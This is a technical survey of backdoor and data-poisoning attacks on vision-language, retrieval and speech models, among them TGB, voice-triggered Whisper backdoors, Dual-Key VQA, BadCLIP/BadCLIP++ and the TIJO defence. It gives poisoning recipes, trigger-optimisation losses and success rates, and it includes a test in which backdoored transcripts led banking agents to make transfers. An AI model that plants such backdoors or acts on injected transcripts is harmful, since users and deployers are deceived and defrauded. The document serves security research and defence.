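| Relabel every example with the word | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Relabel some of them | 60% (SLAKE 50%) | 82.7 | 69.4 | 46.5 |
| Keep them all, add altered copies of other examples | 38% | 65.3 | 32.9 | not tested |
| Keep them all, add AI-written queries | 38% | 4.1 | 0.6 | not tested |

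The attack success rate (ASR) falls as more clean examples contain the trigger word. With "flower" as the trigger, poisoning 116 of 28,225 examples was enough for a perfect ASR, but only because no clean example contained the word. An attacker who can add examples but not relabel existing ones would leave all 116 correct uses of the word in the data.

The AI-written queries failed even though there were as many of them as altered copies. ChatGPT wrote them without being told to match the pictures or the target. The model may have learned to associate Hello Kitty with queries of that kind rather than with the word itself. The AI-written queries also damaged normal searches more than the best attack did. They lowered the share of clean CIRR queries with the right image in the top ten from 82.0% to 75.2%, while the best attack lowered it to 81.4%.

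The SLAKE result needs some caution because the attacker relabelled just ten examples and the test set had only about 20 natural questions containing "gray". The researchers expanded these questions to 312 by inserting words and substituting synonyms.

A strong backdoor with a common trigger is hard to hide. In FashionIQ's test data, about 8% of queries contain "red", so roughly one search in 12 would return Hello Kitty. This is why the researchers wanted to adjust the backdoor's strength. During training, they add a small change d to each poisoned image x, with no pixel moving by more than a set limit. Write t for the text with the trigger word, y* for the attacker's target and L for the training loss. They choose d to make

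L(f(x + d, t), y*)

either as small or as large as possible. If d makes the loss small, the altered image already pushes the model towards Hello Kitty, and training has little left to teach it about the word. If d makes the loss large, the image becomes less useful, and the model has to rely more on the word.

On CIRR, with every "flower" example relabelled, making the loss-reducing change larger cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5.21%. On BLIP-2 trained on FashionIQ, it cut the top-ten ASR from 99.4% to 16.0%. Changes in the opposite direction strengthened the weaker attacks, up to a limit. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

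TGB borrows this method from the model-optimised family. The attacker calculates d from the gradients of the model being trained, much as other attackers calculate an optimised patch. But d is not a trigger, because users' images stay unchanged and the word alone activates the backdoor.

The researchers present the adjustment as a way to avoid modifying the poisoned data, which they consider impractical. That advantage seems small, because their attacker already controls the data and the fine-tuning, and relabelling fewer examples also lowers the ASR. The adjustment is probably more useful for strengthening a backdoor when clean examples contradict it.

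The adjustment also affects how easily the backdoor can be removed. Five passes of clean fine-tuning on CIRR reduced the top-five ASR from 100% to about 10%. The clean data includes "flower" with correct answers, so fine-tuning contradicts the backdoor, which would not happen with a nonsense word. When the attacker had used strong loss-increasing changes during training, the ASR stayed above 60%.

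With the same number of poisoned examples, TGB also beat a patch and a faint overlay, ranking the target first for 98.6% of triggered queries, against 62.4% for the patch and 45.5% for the overlay. The overlay's strength was only 1%, compared with 20% in *BackdoorVLM*, so this is weak evidence about overlays in general.

The evidence that TGB can evade a data filter is weaker. The researchers found that image-text similarity did not separate poisoned examples from clean ones, but they tested this with "tank" as the trigger and a similar garment as the target. A less similar pair, such as a picture of Hello Kitty with "flower", might be easier to detect.

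### One person's voice

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech-recognition models so that one person's ordinary speech activates the backdoor. The attacker needs some recordings of that person and access to the model during fine-tuning, but not to the audio the model later receives. The trigger is the speaker's voice rather than their words, so it leaves no trace in the transcript.

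The researchers at Imperial College London trained each model in two phases. They first taught it to identify speakers as well as transcribe them, with the loss

L = L_transcription + 0.3 L_speaker

Krčo and colleagues then gave the model recordings of the target speaker, labelled "I am hacked", mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. For each target, they used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning model. This is the reverse of a model-optimised trigger, because they leave the voice unchanged and make the model more sensitive to it.

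The table gives the ASR in per cent on real recordings from sessions that the researchers had not used in training.

| Speaker | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.4 |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7 | 91.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5 | 88.7 | 54.6 | 26.8 |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Dev Patel | 49.9 | 96.0 | 80.8 | 8.5 |

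The abstract gives only Dench's figures for Whisper-medium and Parakeet, and she was the easiest target on all four models. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation for Whisper-medium of 14.3 percentage points for Dench and 25.1 for Patel.

False activations on Whisper-medium were rare for randomly chosen speakers, at 1.7% of clips for the Dench backdoor, 0.8% for Watts and none for the other three. They were more common for voices similar to the target's. The Watts backdoor fired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers, and ten of those speakers set it off at least once. On Whisper-large, all 22 false activations from people with Dench's accent came from two speakers. A backdoor with a low average false-activation rate can therefore still be set off repeatedly by a few people, who would probably notice.

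Even a low false-activation rate matters if the target seldom speaks. Suppose Dench speaks in one of every 1,000 clips sent to a transcription service. At a rate of 1.7%, the other 999 clips would produce about 17 false activations, against roughly one genuine activation. The 1.7% comes from only 80 clips in each of three training runs, and Whisper-medium had no false activations on three standard speech datasets, so the true ratio could be much better for the attacker. It would also be better on a device that the target uses every day. The Qwen model is less selective and produced the attacker's phrase on 19.5% of clips in FLEURS, one of the three datasets.

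Whisper's word error rate on FLEURS (roughly the share of words it gets wrong) also rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, so anyone who compared the model with the original would have reason to be suspicious.

The speaker-identification phase had little effect on the attack success rate when the output was a fixed phrase, though it reduced false activations and transcription errors. It helped more when the attacker tried to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not", raising the success rate from 12.6% to 35.0%.

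In another test, Whisper-medium added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93.2% of Dench's transcripts. When Krčo and colleagues passed altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the model. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 45% to 77% of Dench's clips would lead to a transfer.

Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on parliamentary speeches, on celebrity recordings that include the target, or on celebrity recordings that exclude the target.

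| Model and target | Before | Speeches | Celebrities, without target | Celebrities, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, Patel | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, Watts | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

A defender using Whisper doesn't need to know whose voice is the trigger. For Qwen, only recordings of the target removed the backdoor completely in both cases, and a defender would rarely know who the target is. The researchers did not repeat this test with Dench, their strongest target. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, a news report on the study, recommends clean fine-tuning before use and confirming payments through a separate channel.

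Disguising voices before transcription also helped at first. One method, which generates new speech in a different voice, reduced the attack success rate for Patel on Whisper-medium to zero, but the rate rose to 64.4% when the attacker added disguised recordings to the training data. Krčo and colleagues don't report how often other people's disguised speech activated the backdoor, so this second model may have learned to respond to the disguise as well as to Patel.

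### An adaptive output with an ordinary trigger

*Phantasia* calls its attack on VLMs "context-adaptive", which could suggest a content-aware trigger. In fact, only the malicious answer adapts. The attacker adds faint random noise to the image and trains the model to answer a hidden question instead of the user's. Write x for the image, n for the noise, q for the user's question and q* for the hidden one. The aim is

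f(x + n, q) = f(x, q*)

If a user asks what someone is holding and the hidden question is about the most prominent colours, the model might answer "blue and white". The answer changes with the picture, but the noise doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

The researchers' comparison supports this reading. Replacing the noise with a patch lowered the attack success rate only from 73.1% to 72.6% on a set of questions about images, and from 20.4% to 20.2% on captions. The caption figures look low because they measure how closely the wording matches an expected answer. When captions were instead judged on whether they followed the attacker's instruction, both triggers succeeded every time.

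An adaptive trigger, such as a style or a voice, makes the input look ordinary, but the output may still contain the same link or phrase every time, which is how BAIT caught most of the style backdoors. *Phantasia* adapts the answer instead, so the output looks ordinary, but the attack leaves a detectable change in the image. ONION-R, an adaptation of ONION that removes suspicious words from answers, left Phantasia's answers unchanged. A version of STRIP did detect the attack when the hidden question called for a different kind of answer from the user's question, such as two words instead of a full caption.

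*Phantasia* uses noise as a trigger partly because noise occurs naturally, for example in photographs taken in poor light. That could make the trigger less suspicious, but it brings back the risk of accidental activation. The reported tests on clean inputs used standard photograph collections, so they don't show how often a grainy picture would set off the backdoor.

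## A patch optimised for a frozen image detector, paired with a fixed word

An attacker who has a copy of part of the victim's model can tailor the trigger to it. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) did this for models that answer questions about pictures. They used the part of the model that processes images to compute a small image patch, and paired the patch with a fixed word. The backdoor was meant to activate only when both were present.

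Walmer and colleagues describe their paper as the first study of backdoors in multimodal models. They cite Carlini and Terzis, who had backdoored CLIP earlier the same year, but CLIP only compares images with texts. The claim holds better for models that combine an image and a text to produce an answer.

### The detector and the answering model

In visual question answering, a user supplies a picture and a question, such as "What colour is the bus?", and the model gives a short answer. Most models of the time followed the two-part design from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017). An object detector finds regions of interest in the picture and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each one. A second model receives these features and the question, and chooses an answer from a fixed list. In *Pythia v0.1* (2018), which built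 on this design, the detector produces 2,048 numbers per region, and the question determines how much weight each region gets.

Developers usually trained only the answering model and left the detector unchanged, which let them run it once on every image and store the features. Walmer and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who trains the answering model and passes it to a user, while the detector comes from a trusted source and neither the attacker nor the user can alter it.

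A plain patch is a problem for the attacker because the frozen detector can't learn to recognise it. The detector passes on only its 36 highest-scoring regions, and if none of them covers the patch, the answering model gets little or no sign of it. In Walmer and colleagues' examples, plain squares often produced no new region. When they did, the label varied. The detector sometimes labelled a magenta square as a lit screen and a blue one as a blue sign.

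### Making a patch that the detector recognises

The attacker first chooses an object and an attribute for the patch to represent, such as purple flowers. Walmer and colleagues looked for combinations common enough for the detector to recognise reliably but rare enough to stand out. Blue sky would be a poor choice, since one detector found it 53,453 times in the training images. The researchers also preferred small objects that could plausibly appear in most scenes.

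The attacker then adjusts the patch until the detector reports purple flowers. Paste a patch p on an image, and let oᵢ and aᵢ be the probabilities that the detector gives to "flowers" and "purple" in region i. The attacker looks for

p* = arg min over p of Σᵢ [ −log oᵢ − λ log aᵢ ]

averaged over many images, where λ sets how much the attribute counts. If the detector gives "flowers" a probability of 0.01 in some region, that region adds 4.6 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The attacker calculates gradients through the detector but changes only the patch. Nothing in the formula requires the result to look like flowers to a person. Making one patch took less than an hour on a single graphics processor for the smallest detector and five or six hours for the largest.

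The patch is a model-optimised trigger, although the attacker makes it without using the answering model. Its only purpose is to leave a strong, consistent trace in the detector's features.

Finally, the attacker trains the answering model on data that includes three equal groups of altered examples. The first group has both the word and the patch, with the attacker's answer. The second has only the word and the third has only the patch, and both keep the correct answers. In the main experiments these groups together made up 1% of the training data, so about a third of 1% carried the attacker's answer.

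The examples with a single trigger were essential. When Walmer and colleagues left them out, the word alone activated the backdoor 100% of the time in models trained with a plain patch and 98.2% of the time in those trained with an optimised one. A patch that the detector recognises easily is therefore not enough to make the model use it. *BackdoorVLM* later found the same imbalance between text and image triggers in VLMs.

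### One question in four versions

In one of the backdoors, the trigger word is "consider", at the start of the question, and the attacker's target answer is "wallet". Suppose a user asks about the colour of a red bus. The table gives the answer the attacker wants in each case and the percentage of the whole test set for which the models answered "wallet", averaged over eight models.

| Input | Answer the attacker wants | "Wallet", plain magenta patch | "Wallet", optimised patch |
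|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trigger | "red" | not reported | not reported |
| Word only | "red" | 22.7 | 1.1 |
| Patch only | "red" | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Both | "wallet" | 78.5 | 98.3 |

Walmer and colleagues report that, on inputs with neither trigger, the backdoored models' accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the roughly 60.8% achieved by models with no backdoor.

The model follows the two-key rule closely with the optimised patch, but with the magenta patch it often responds to the word alone. This inflates the 78.5%, because some of the inputs it counts would have produced "wallet" without the patch. When Walmer and colleagues used the magenta patch as the only trigger, the ASR was 61.2%, compared with 97.3% for the optimised patch and 100% for the word.

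In attention maps for three examples with optimised patches, the model gave most weight to the patch when the question contained the trigger word, and to the objects the question was about when it didn't. The model uses the question to decide which image regions matter, so the trigger word may make the rule work by directing attention to the patch, though three examples are too few to establish this.

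### Plain and optimised patches compared

Walmer and colleagues tested five plain colours, five optimised patches, and five photo crops showing the same objects as the optimised patches. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

| Patch | Both triggers | Word only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 74.4 | 29.1 |
| Crop from a photograph | 68.7 | 38.8 |
| Optimised | 91.6 | 7.4 |

The abstract's figure of "over 98%" describes the best optimised patch, the purple flowers. The other four reached between 89.3% and 91.4%.

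The crops did worse than the plain colours, which is surprising because some of the results for VLMs and robots suggested that recognisable objects make better triggers. A crop of real purple flowers had an ASR of 70.7%, against 98.3% for the patch optimised to be detected as purple flowers. A person would recognise a small picture of flowers pasted into the middle of an unrelated photograph, but the detector apparently doesn't report it reliably, and the trigger only works through what the detector passes on.

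The optimised patch also needed far less poisoned data than the magenta patch. With 0.1% of the data altered, the optimised patch had an ASR of 91.1%, and the word alone had 1.3%. With 10% altered, the magenta patch still had a lower ASR, 87.1%, and the word alone had 14.1%. The optimised patch was also effective at a smaller size. With sides 7.5% as long as the image's shorter side, it reached 95.7%, while a magenta patch with sides of 20%, about seven times the area, reached 89.1%. Moving the patch to random positions lowered the magenta patch's ASR to 71.4% but left the optimised patch's at 98.5%.

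### Choice of detector and answering model

A larger experiment covered four detectors and ten answering models, with new trigger words, patches and target answers. The table shows the ASR in per cent, averaged over the ten answering models.

| Detector | Plain, both | Plain, word only | Optimised, both | Optimised, word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 21.8 | 88.2 | 10.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.3 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 3.6 |
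| ResNeXt-152 | 80.6 | 17.7 | 94.5 | 3.6 |
| ResNeXt-152, improved version | 74.1 | 26.0 | 89.9 | 6.2 |

Walmer and colleagues conclude that more complex detectors are generally more vulnerable, though they could not explain why the improved version was an exception. The evidence for this trend is weak because each detector had its own patches, and the choice of patch mattered as much as the choice of detector. On ResNet-50, the new optimised patches averaged 88.2%, ten points below the purple flowers on the same detector.

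Optimisation doesn't guarantee a good patch either. Walmer and colleagues made ten candidate patches for each detector, trained eight models with each candidate, and kept the best three. One of the rejected patches, a blue pen for the improved ResNeXt-152, had an ASR of 70.5%, and the word alone had an ASR of 37.7%. With plain patches on the same detector and answering model, the averages were 75.8% and 29.7% respectively. The plain colours in the large experiment were chosen at random, so keeping only the best optimised patches gave them a further advantage. A real attacker could select patches the same way, but would have to train many more models.

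The choice of answering model had little effect on the ASR when both triggers were present. On ResNet-50 with optimised patches, the ASR was 88.0% for the smallest model, with 23 million parameters, and 88.6% for the largest, with 210 million. The larger model was better at ignoring the word on its own, with an ASR of 7.2% against 12.2%. The extra capacity mostly helped the more complex models learn not to respond to the word alone, although Walmer and colleagues describe these models as more vulnerable.

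### What two keys were meant to gain

Like other combined triggers, a two-key backdoor should be hard to set off by accident and hard to detect with defences that check only images or only text. Walmer and colleagues emphasise the first benefit, arguing that the chance of accidental discovery becomes "exponentially smaller".

Suppose that one question in 1,000 starts with "consider", and that one image in 1,000 contains something the model treats like the patch, independently of the question. A backdoor triggered by the word alone would activate by accident once in 1,000 questions, and one that activated only when both triggers were present would do so about once in a million. At the measured rates, a backdoor using the optimised patch would activate by accident about once in 70,000 questions, and one using the magenta patch about once in 4,400. Adding a patch therefore reduces accidental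 activations, but the size of the reduction depends mostly on how rarely the word alone activates the backdoor.

Choosing a meaning for the patch may create another way to trigger the backdoor by accident. The detector also reports purple flowers when they are really there, so a question starting with "consider" about a photograph of a garden might produce the answer "wallet". Choosing an uncommon combination of object and attribute makes this less likely. Walmer and colleagues report no test of it.

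Requiring both the patch and the word makes the backdoor harder to use, because the attacker must control both the image and the question. It also doesn't hide the patch, which is a conspicuous square in the middle of the picture.

### Reconstructing both triggers

Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 models for testing defences. It contains 240 clean models, 240 with two-key backdoors, and 360 with a single trigger (a word, a plain patch or an optimised patch). Researchers later tested the attack on CLIP, under the name TrojVQA.

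Sur, Sikka and colleagues, including Walmer, used the collection to develop a defence called *TIJO* (2023). The defender has a suspect model and a few clean examples, and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. Like Neural Cleanse, TIJO searches for a trigger that would push the model towards a given answer, but it searches for a word and an image trigger at the same time.

Sur and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the patch as pixels and ran into the attacker's original problem. A random starting patch often leaves no trace in the detector's output, so the gradient gives no indication of how to improve it. Forcing the detector to include a region around the patch didn't help. They therefore skipped the pixels and searched for a change to the features. Write D for the detector, g for the answering model, x for an image, q for a question and y for a candidate answer. TIJO looks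 for a word t and a list of numbers f that minimise the average of

L( y, g(t + q, D(x) + f) )

Here t + q is the question with the word in front, and L is a loss that is small when the model answers y. TIJO adds f to the features of all 36 regions and changes it in small steps. A word can't change gradually, so TIJO uses the gradient to estimate which word in the vocabulary would lower the loss most, and switches to it. It repeats the search for every possible answer and keeps the lowest loss. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then checks whether that loss is low enough to suggest a backdoor.

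The table gives each method's AUROC for telling two-key models from clean ones.

| Method | What it examines | Plain patch | Optimised patch | All two-key models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Final layer's weights | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DBS | Text | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Neural Cleanse | Image | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TABOR | Image | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| TIJO, word only | Text | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
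| TIJO, features only | Image | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, joint | Both | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

TIJO's abstract reports an improvement from 0.6 to 0.92 over single-modality methods, but the 0.6 comes from weight analysis, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Earlier methods that reconstruct a trigger in one modality did no better than guessing. The fairest way to measure what the joint search adds is probably to compare its 0.92 with the 0.67 from TIJO's own search for features alone.

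Single-modality reconstruction fails because the attacker also trained the model on examples with only the word and examples with only the patch, all with correct answers. A defender who tries words on clean images is therefore testing inputs on which the model was trained to behave normally. When the backdoor had only one trigger, searching in the right modality achieved an AUROC of 0.98 for words and at least 0.99 for patches. The joint search scored at least 0.95 on these models too, so a defender does not need to know in advance which kind of trigger to look for.

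The word-only search also failed for plain-patch models, even though the real trigger word alone activated those backdoors on about 21% of questions. That may be too few for the word to lower the average loss enough for the search to find it.

Optimised patches were harder to detect than plain ones (0.86 against 0.97). The attacker therefore seems to gain some resistance to this defence as well as a higher ASR, though the figure for optimised patches varied considerably between test splits.

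### Limits of the defence

At its best threshold, TIJO classified 85.6% of the two-key and clean models correctly. Some clean models had a loss near zero, meaning TIJO found a word and features that together controlled them although nobody had planted a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme that supported both papers, calls such weaknesses "natural trojans" and says they generally complicate defenders' work.

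The search also recovers the word more reliably than the patch. TIJO found the exact trigger word for 75.6% of two-key models, and some of its misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder". Sur and colleagues then tried to turn the reconstructed features back into image patches. Some of these resembled the real optimised patches, but they rarely worked. Even with the reconstructed word added, their average success rate was at most 27% for any type of answering model and close to zero for most types. A defender could reject the model or filter out the word, but would not know reliably what patch to look for.

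Checking inputs one at a time was less successful. Sur and colleagues tested STRIP-ViTA, a version of STRIP for several kinds of data, on the two-key models. It missed 65% to 77% of triggered inputs at a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of clean ones.

The TIJO paper leaves attacks designed to evade its method for later work. Such attacks seem feasible, because Reese and colleagues describe a method, GRASP, that changes how a backdoored model responds near the trigger so that gradient-based searches fail to find it. TIJO also depends on trying every possible answer, which is practical when the model chooses from a fixed list, but a VLM that writes its own text has no such list.

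## A patch optimised in CLIP's shared embedding space

Walmer and colleagues optimised a patch so that a frozen object detector would detect it. An attacker with a copy of CLIP can optimise a patch more directly, by measuring how close the embedding of a patched photograph is to that of the phrase "a photo of a banana" and adjusting the patch to bring them closer.

Liang and colleagues built BadCLIP on this idea in 2024. If a patch already moves image embeddings towards those of bananas in the clean model, poisoning should change the weights less, and clean fine-tuning should have less to undo. Clean fine-tuning also preserves the model's ability to recognise real bananas, so the backdoor may survive if triggered images have embeddings similar to those of real bananas.

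In February 2026, Liang and colleagues published a successor, BadCLIP++, which changed the loss, the patch's appearance and the way the captions were written. In the main experiments for both attacks, they fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on 500,000 pairs. They poisoned 1,500 of these (0.3%), with "banana" as the target.

A plain patch of random noise also does well in this setting, with an ASR of 97.0%, against 98.8% for BadCLIP and 99.99% for BadCLIP++. The case for optimising the patch therefore depends mostly on how well the backdoor works later, for instance when someone cleans the model or uses only its image embeddings.

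### BadCLIP's text and image losses

BadCLIP's attacker freezes CLIP and changes only the patch. Write vᵢ for the embedding of image i with the patch on it, tᵢ* for the embedding of a caption about bananas, tⱼ for the captions in the batch, s for similarity and τ for CLIP's temperature. The text loss is

L_text = −Σᵢ log( exp(s(vᵢ, tᵢ*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) )

This loss is the image-to-caption half of CLIP's training loss, with a banana caption in place of the true one. Reducing it moves the embedding of a patched dog image towards the banana captions and away from the others.

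The other part is a triplet loss, which compares an image with one example it should resemble and one it should not. Here the patched image should resemble a real photograph of a banana, b, and should not resemble its own unpatched original, x. For one image, with d as the distance between embeddings, the loss is

L_image = max(0, d(v, b) − d(v, x) + margin)

Suppose the margin is 1 and a patched dog is 1.2 away from the banana and 0.9 away from the original dog. The loss is 1.2 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.3. If a better patch changes the distances to 0.4 and 1.5, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero and this term no longer affects the patch. The attacker minimises L_text plus a weighted L_image.

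Liang and colleagues tested each loss separately. Before any cleaning, the text loss alone gave an ASR of 98.5% and the image loss alone gave 97.2%. After CleanCLIP, the clean fine-tuning method of Bansal and colleagues, the ASR was 74.5% with the text loss alone, 65.2% with the image loss alone and 87.6% with both.

The attacker also chooses which images to poison. BadCLIP uses equal numbers of images that CLIP nearly classifies as bananas, images that look nothing like bananas, and random images. In the supplementary material of *BadCLIP*, poisoning only images of the first kind gave an ASR of 24.5% after CleanCLIP, compared with 72.5% for random images. An image that already resembles a banana probably gives the model another way to fit the caption, so the model learns less about the patch.

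Neither paper reports how often the finished patch makes the model answer "banana" before any poisoning. That figure would show directly how much of each attack's effect comes from the patch alone.

### The three terms in BadCLIP++

A triplet loss depends on which examples the attacker samples, and it doesn't control how the triggered images are arranged as a group. BadCLIP++ replaces it with two terms that control this arrangement, and keeps a simpler version of the text loss.

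Write v̄ for the average embedding of n triggered images and b̄ for the average embedding of real banana photographs. The first term makes the triggered images cluster:

L_cluster = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

The next moves the centre of that cluster towards the bananas, until the squared distance is no more than a small tolerance ε:

L_centre = max(‖v̄ − b̄‖² − ε, 0)

The last makes each triggered image match a banana caption:

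L_caption = −(1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, tᵢ*)

The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three, again with the model frozen:

L_trigger = λ₁L_cluster + λ₂L_centre + L_caption

A two-dimensional example shows why all three are useful. Suppose the embeddings are points on a plane, with real banana photographs centred on (3, 1). With a poor patch, images of a dog, a bus and a cup are at (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their centre is (1, 1), so L_cluster is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.33, and the squared distance from their centre to the bananas is 4. A good patch would move all three points close to (3, 1), bringing both numbers near zero.

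Neither term is enough alone. L_cluster would be zero if all three images landed at (−5, 4), far from any banana. L_centre would be zero if the dog were at (3, 6), the bus at (3, −4) and the cup at (3, 1), because their average is right even though the dog and the bus are in the wrong place.

L_caption depends only on an embedding's direction from the origin. If the banana captions lie in the direction of (3, 1), an image embedded at (30, 10) matches them perfectly but is far from the banana photographs. The terms work the same way in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions or more.

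### Blending the target into the caption

BadCLIP gives each poisoned image a genuine caption about bananas. In one example from the supplementary material, a photograph of a plant with orange berries has a caption about a baby eating a banana.

BadCLIP++ makes the mismatch less obvious by keeping the original caption and inserting a banana phrase at a random position. "A dog asleep on a sofa" might become "a dog asleep a ripe banana on a sofa". Most of the caption still describes the picture, but there is no banana in it, and the random position often makes the sentence ungrammatical. One filter that uses a VLM to check whether image and caption agree still flagged 58.2% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 64.4% for BadCLIP.

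Blending also makes the attack harder. The new caption's embedding partly represents a dog and a sofa, so matching the image to it teaches the model less about bananas. When Liang and colleagues used blended captions with the original BadCLIP patch, the ASR fell from 98.8% to 63.2%.

They recovered most of this loss by choosing which captions to alter. The attacker chooses captions one at a time so that the average embedding of the blended captions, (1/K) Σᵢ tᵢ for K captions, stays as close as possible to the average embedding of ordinary banana captions. With the new patch, choosing captions this way raised the ASR from 91.8% to 98.9%.

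More natural wording worked less well. Before this selection step, captions rewritten by a GPT model to mention the target had an ASR of 79.6%, compared with 91.8% for random insertion. Hiding zero-width characters inside the target word, which doesn't visibly change the caption, gave an ASR of 0.03%.

### A small but visible patch

The BadCLIP++ trigger is an opaque black-and-white square that resembles a QR code and covers about 0.5% of the image, as Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard did. Anyone looking at the image can see the pattern, although Liang and colleagues describe it as "imperceptible". Optimisation changes how CLIP represents the square, but nothing in the loss makes it hard for people to see.

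The choice of pattern may still help the attacker, because QR codes are common on packaging and posters and a viewer may ignore the square. But it would look strange over a field, for example, and the attack positions it at random, so it will often be in odd places. A close look would also show that it is not a real QR code, because standard ones have at least 21 × 21 cells. The researchers did not test whether people find the patch suspicious.

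### What needs only poisoned data

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) call BadCLIP a "gray-box" attack because the attacker needs a model to optimise the patch on. Liang and colleagues call the same stage of BadCLIP++ "black-box" because the attacker changes only the victim's data. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, and the attacker can use OpenAI's public CLIP weights as the model.

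The second stage of BadCLIP++ does require control over training. The attacker adds two terms to the training loss. One is 1 − cos(v, t), averaged over the poisoned pairs, where v is the triggered image and t its blended caption. It makes each pair agree more closely. The other penalises changes to weights that matter for clean performance:

Σₙ Fₙ(θₙ − θₙ⁰)²

Here θₙ is a weight, θₙ⁰ is its value in the clean model, and Fₙ estimates its importance. The more important a weight is, the closer it has to stay to its original value.

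The table shows the ASR before any cleaning as the researchers added each part in turn.

| Attack | Access needed | ASR, % |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP's patch with blended captions | Data and a copy of CLIP | 63.2 |
| Add the centre term | Data and a copy of CLIP | 84.3 |
| Add the cluster term | Data and a copy of CLIP | 91.8 |
| Add caption selection | Data and a copy of CLIP | 98.9 |
| Add the agreement loss | Control of training | 99.99 |
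| Add the weight penalty | Control of training | 99.99 |

Controlling the training adds only about one percentage point to the ASR here. Its main effect appears after CleanCLIP, when the ASR was 81.1% for the version that needs only poisoned data and 99.98% for the full version. The near-perfect persistence reported in the paper's abstract therefore applies to an attacker who trains and publishes the model.

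The original BadCLIP uses CLIP's ordinary training loss. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, but point out that the same poisoned dataset would work if the victim trained the model.

Even the data-only experiments start from a clean, pretrained CLIP, and the idea that the patch gives poisoning a head start depends on this. If a developer trains from random weights on poisoned data, there is no earlier model in which the patch already resembles a banana. The patch might still help, since a new CLIP could learn to represent it in much the same way, but neither paper tests this.

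### The argument for persistence

Both papers offer a mathematical argument that clean fine-tuning should leave the backdoor in place. It compares two gradients. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered images match banana captions. One step of clean fine-tuning moves the weights by −ηg_c, where η is the step size. The change in the backdoor loss is then at most

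−η(g_b · g_c) + ½Kη²‖g_c‖²

where K is a limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, g_b · g_c is positive and the first term reduces the backdoor loss. The second term can increase it, but it shrinks with the square of the step size, so for a small enough step the first term wins. "To first order" means considering only the first term.

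*BadCLIP* (2024) makes an argument in its supplementary material that covers only that term. It reasons that poisoned pairs resemble real banana pairs, assumes that the gradients are therefore not opposed, and concludes that fine-tuning will not raise the backdoor loss. But whether the gradients are opposed is the main question.

The theorem for BadCLIP++ tries to derive this condition from the positions of the embeddings. Let n̄ be the average embedding of images that aren't bananas, and define

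u = b̄ − n̄ and Δ = v̄ − b̄

So u points from the other images to the bananas, and Δ is the remaining gap between the bananas and the triggered images. The proof uses a simplified picture in which the clean gradient lies along u and the backdoor gradient along u + Δ, which points from the other images to the triggered ones. Their product is

u · (u + Δ) ≥ ‖u‖(‖u‖ − ‖Δ‖)

This product is positive whenever the triggered images are closer to the bananas than the bananas are to the other images. In the two-dimensional sketch, if the other images are at (0, 1) and the bananas at (3, 1), u is (3, 0). If the triggered images are centred on (2, 1), u + Δ is (2, 0) and the product is 6, so the gradients agree. If they are centred on (−1, 1), the product is −3 and clean training works against the backdoor.

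The weights affect some directions in the embedding space more strongly than others, so the result for embeddings doesn't apply directly to the weights. The theorem corrects for this with κ, the ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest, and requires ‖u‖ > κ‖Δ‖. If κ is 10, the distance between the bananas and the other images must be more than ten times the distance between the triggered images and the bananas.

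### How far the assumptions limit the conclusion

The guarantee covers a single small step, but the fine-tuning defence that Liang and colleagues tested takes about 15,600 (100,000 clean pairs in batches of 64, repeated ten times). The conditions would have to hold at every step. The paper says that the attacker's agreement loss and weight penalty keep the model in the required region, but those terms are part of the attacker's training, and a defender need not use them.

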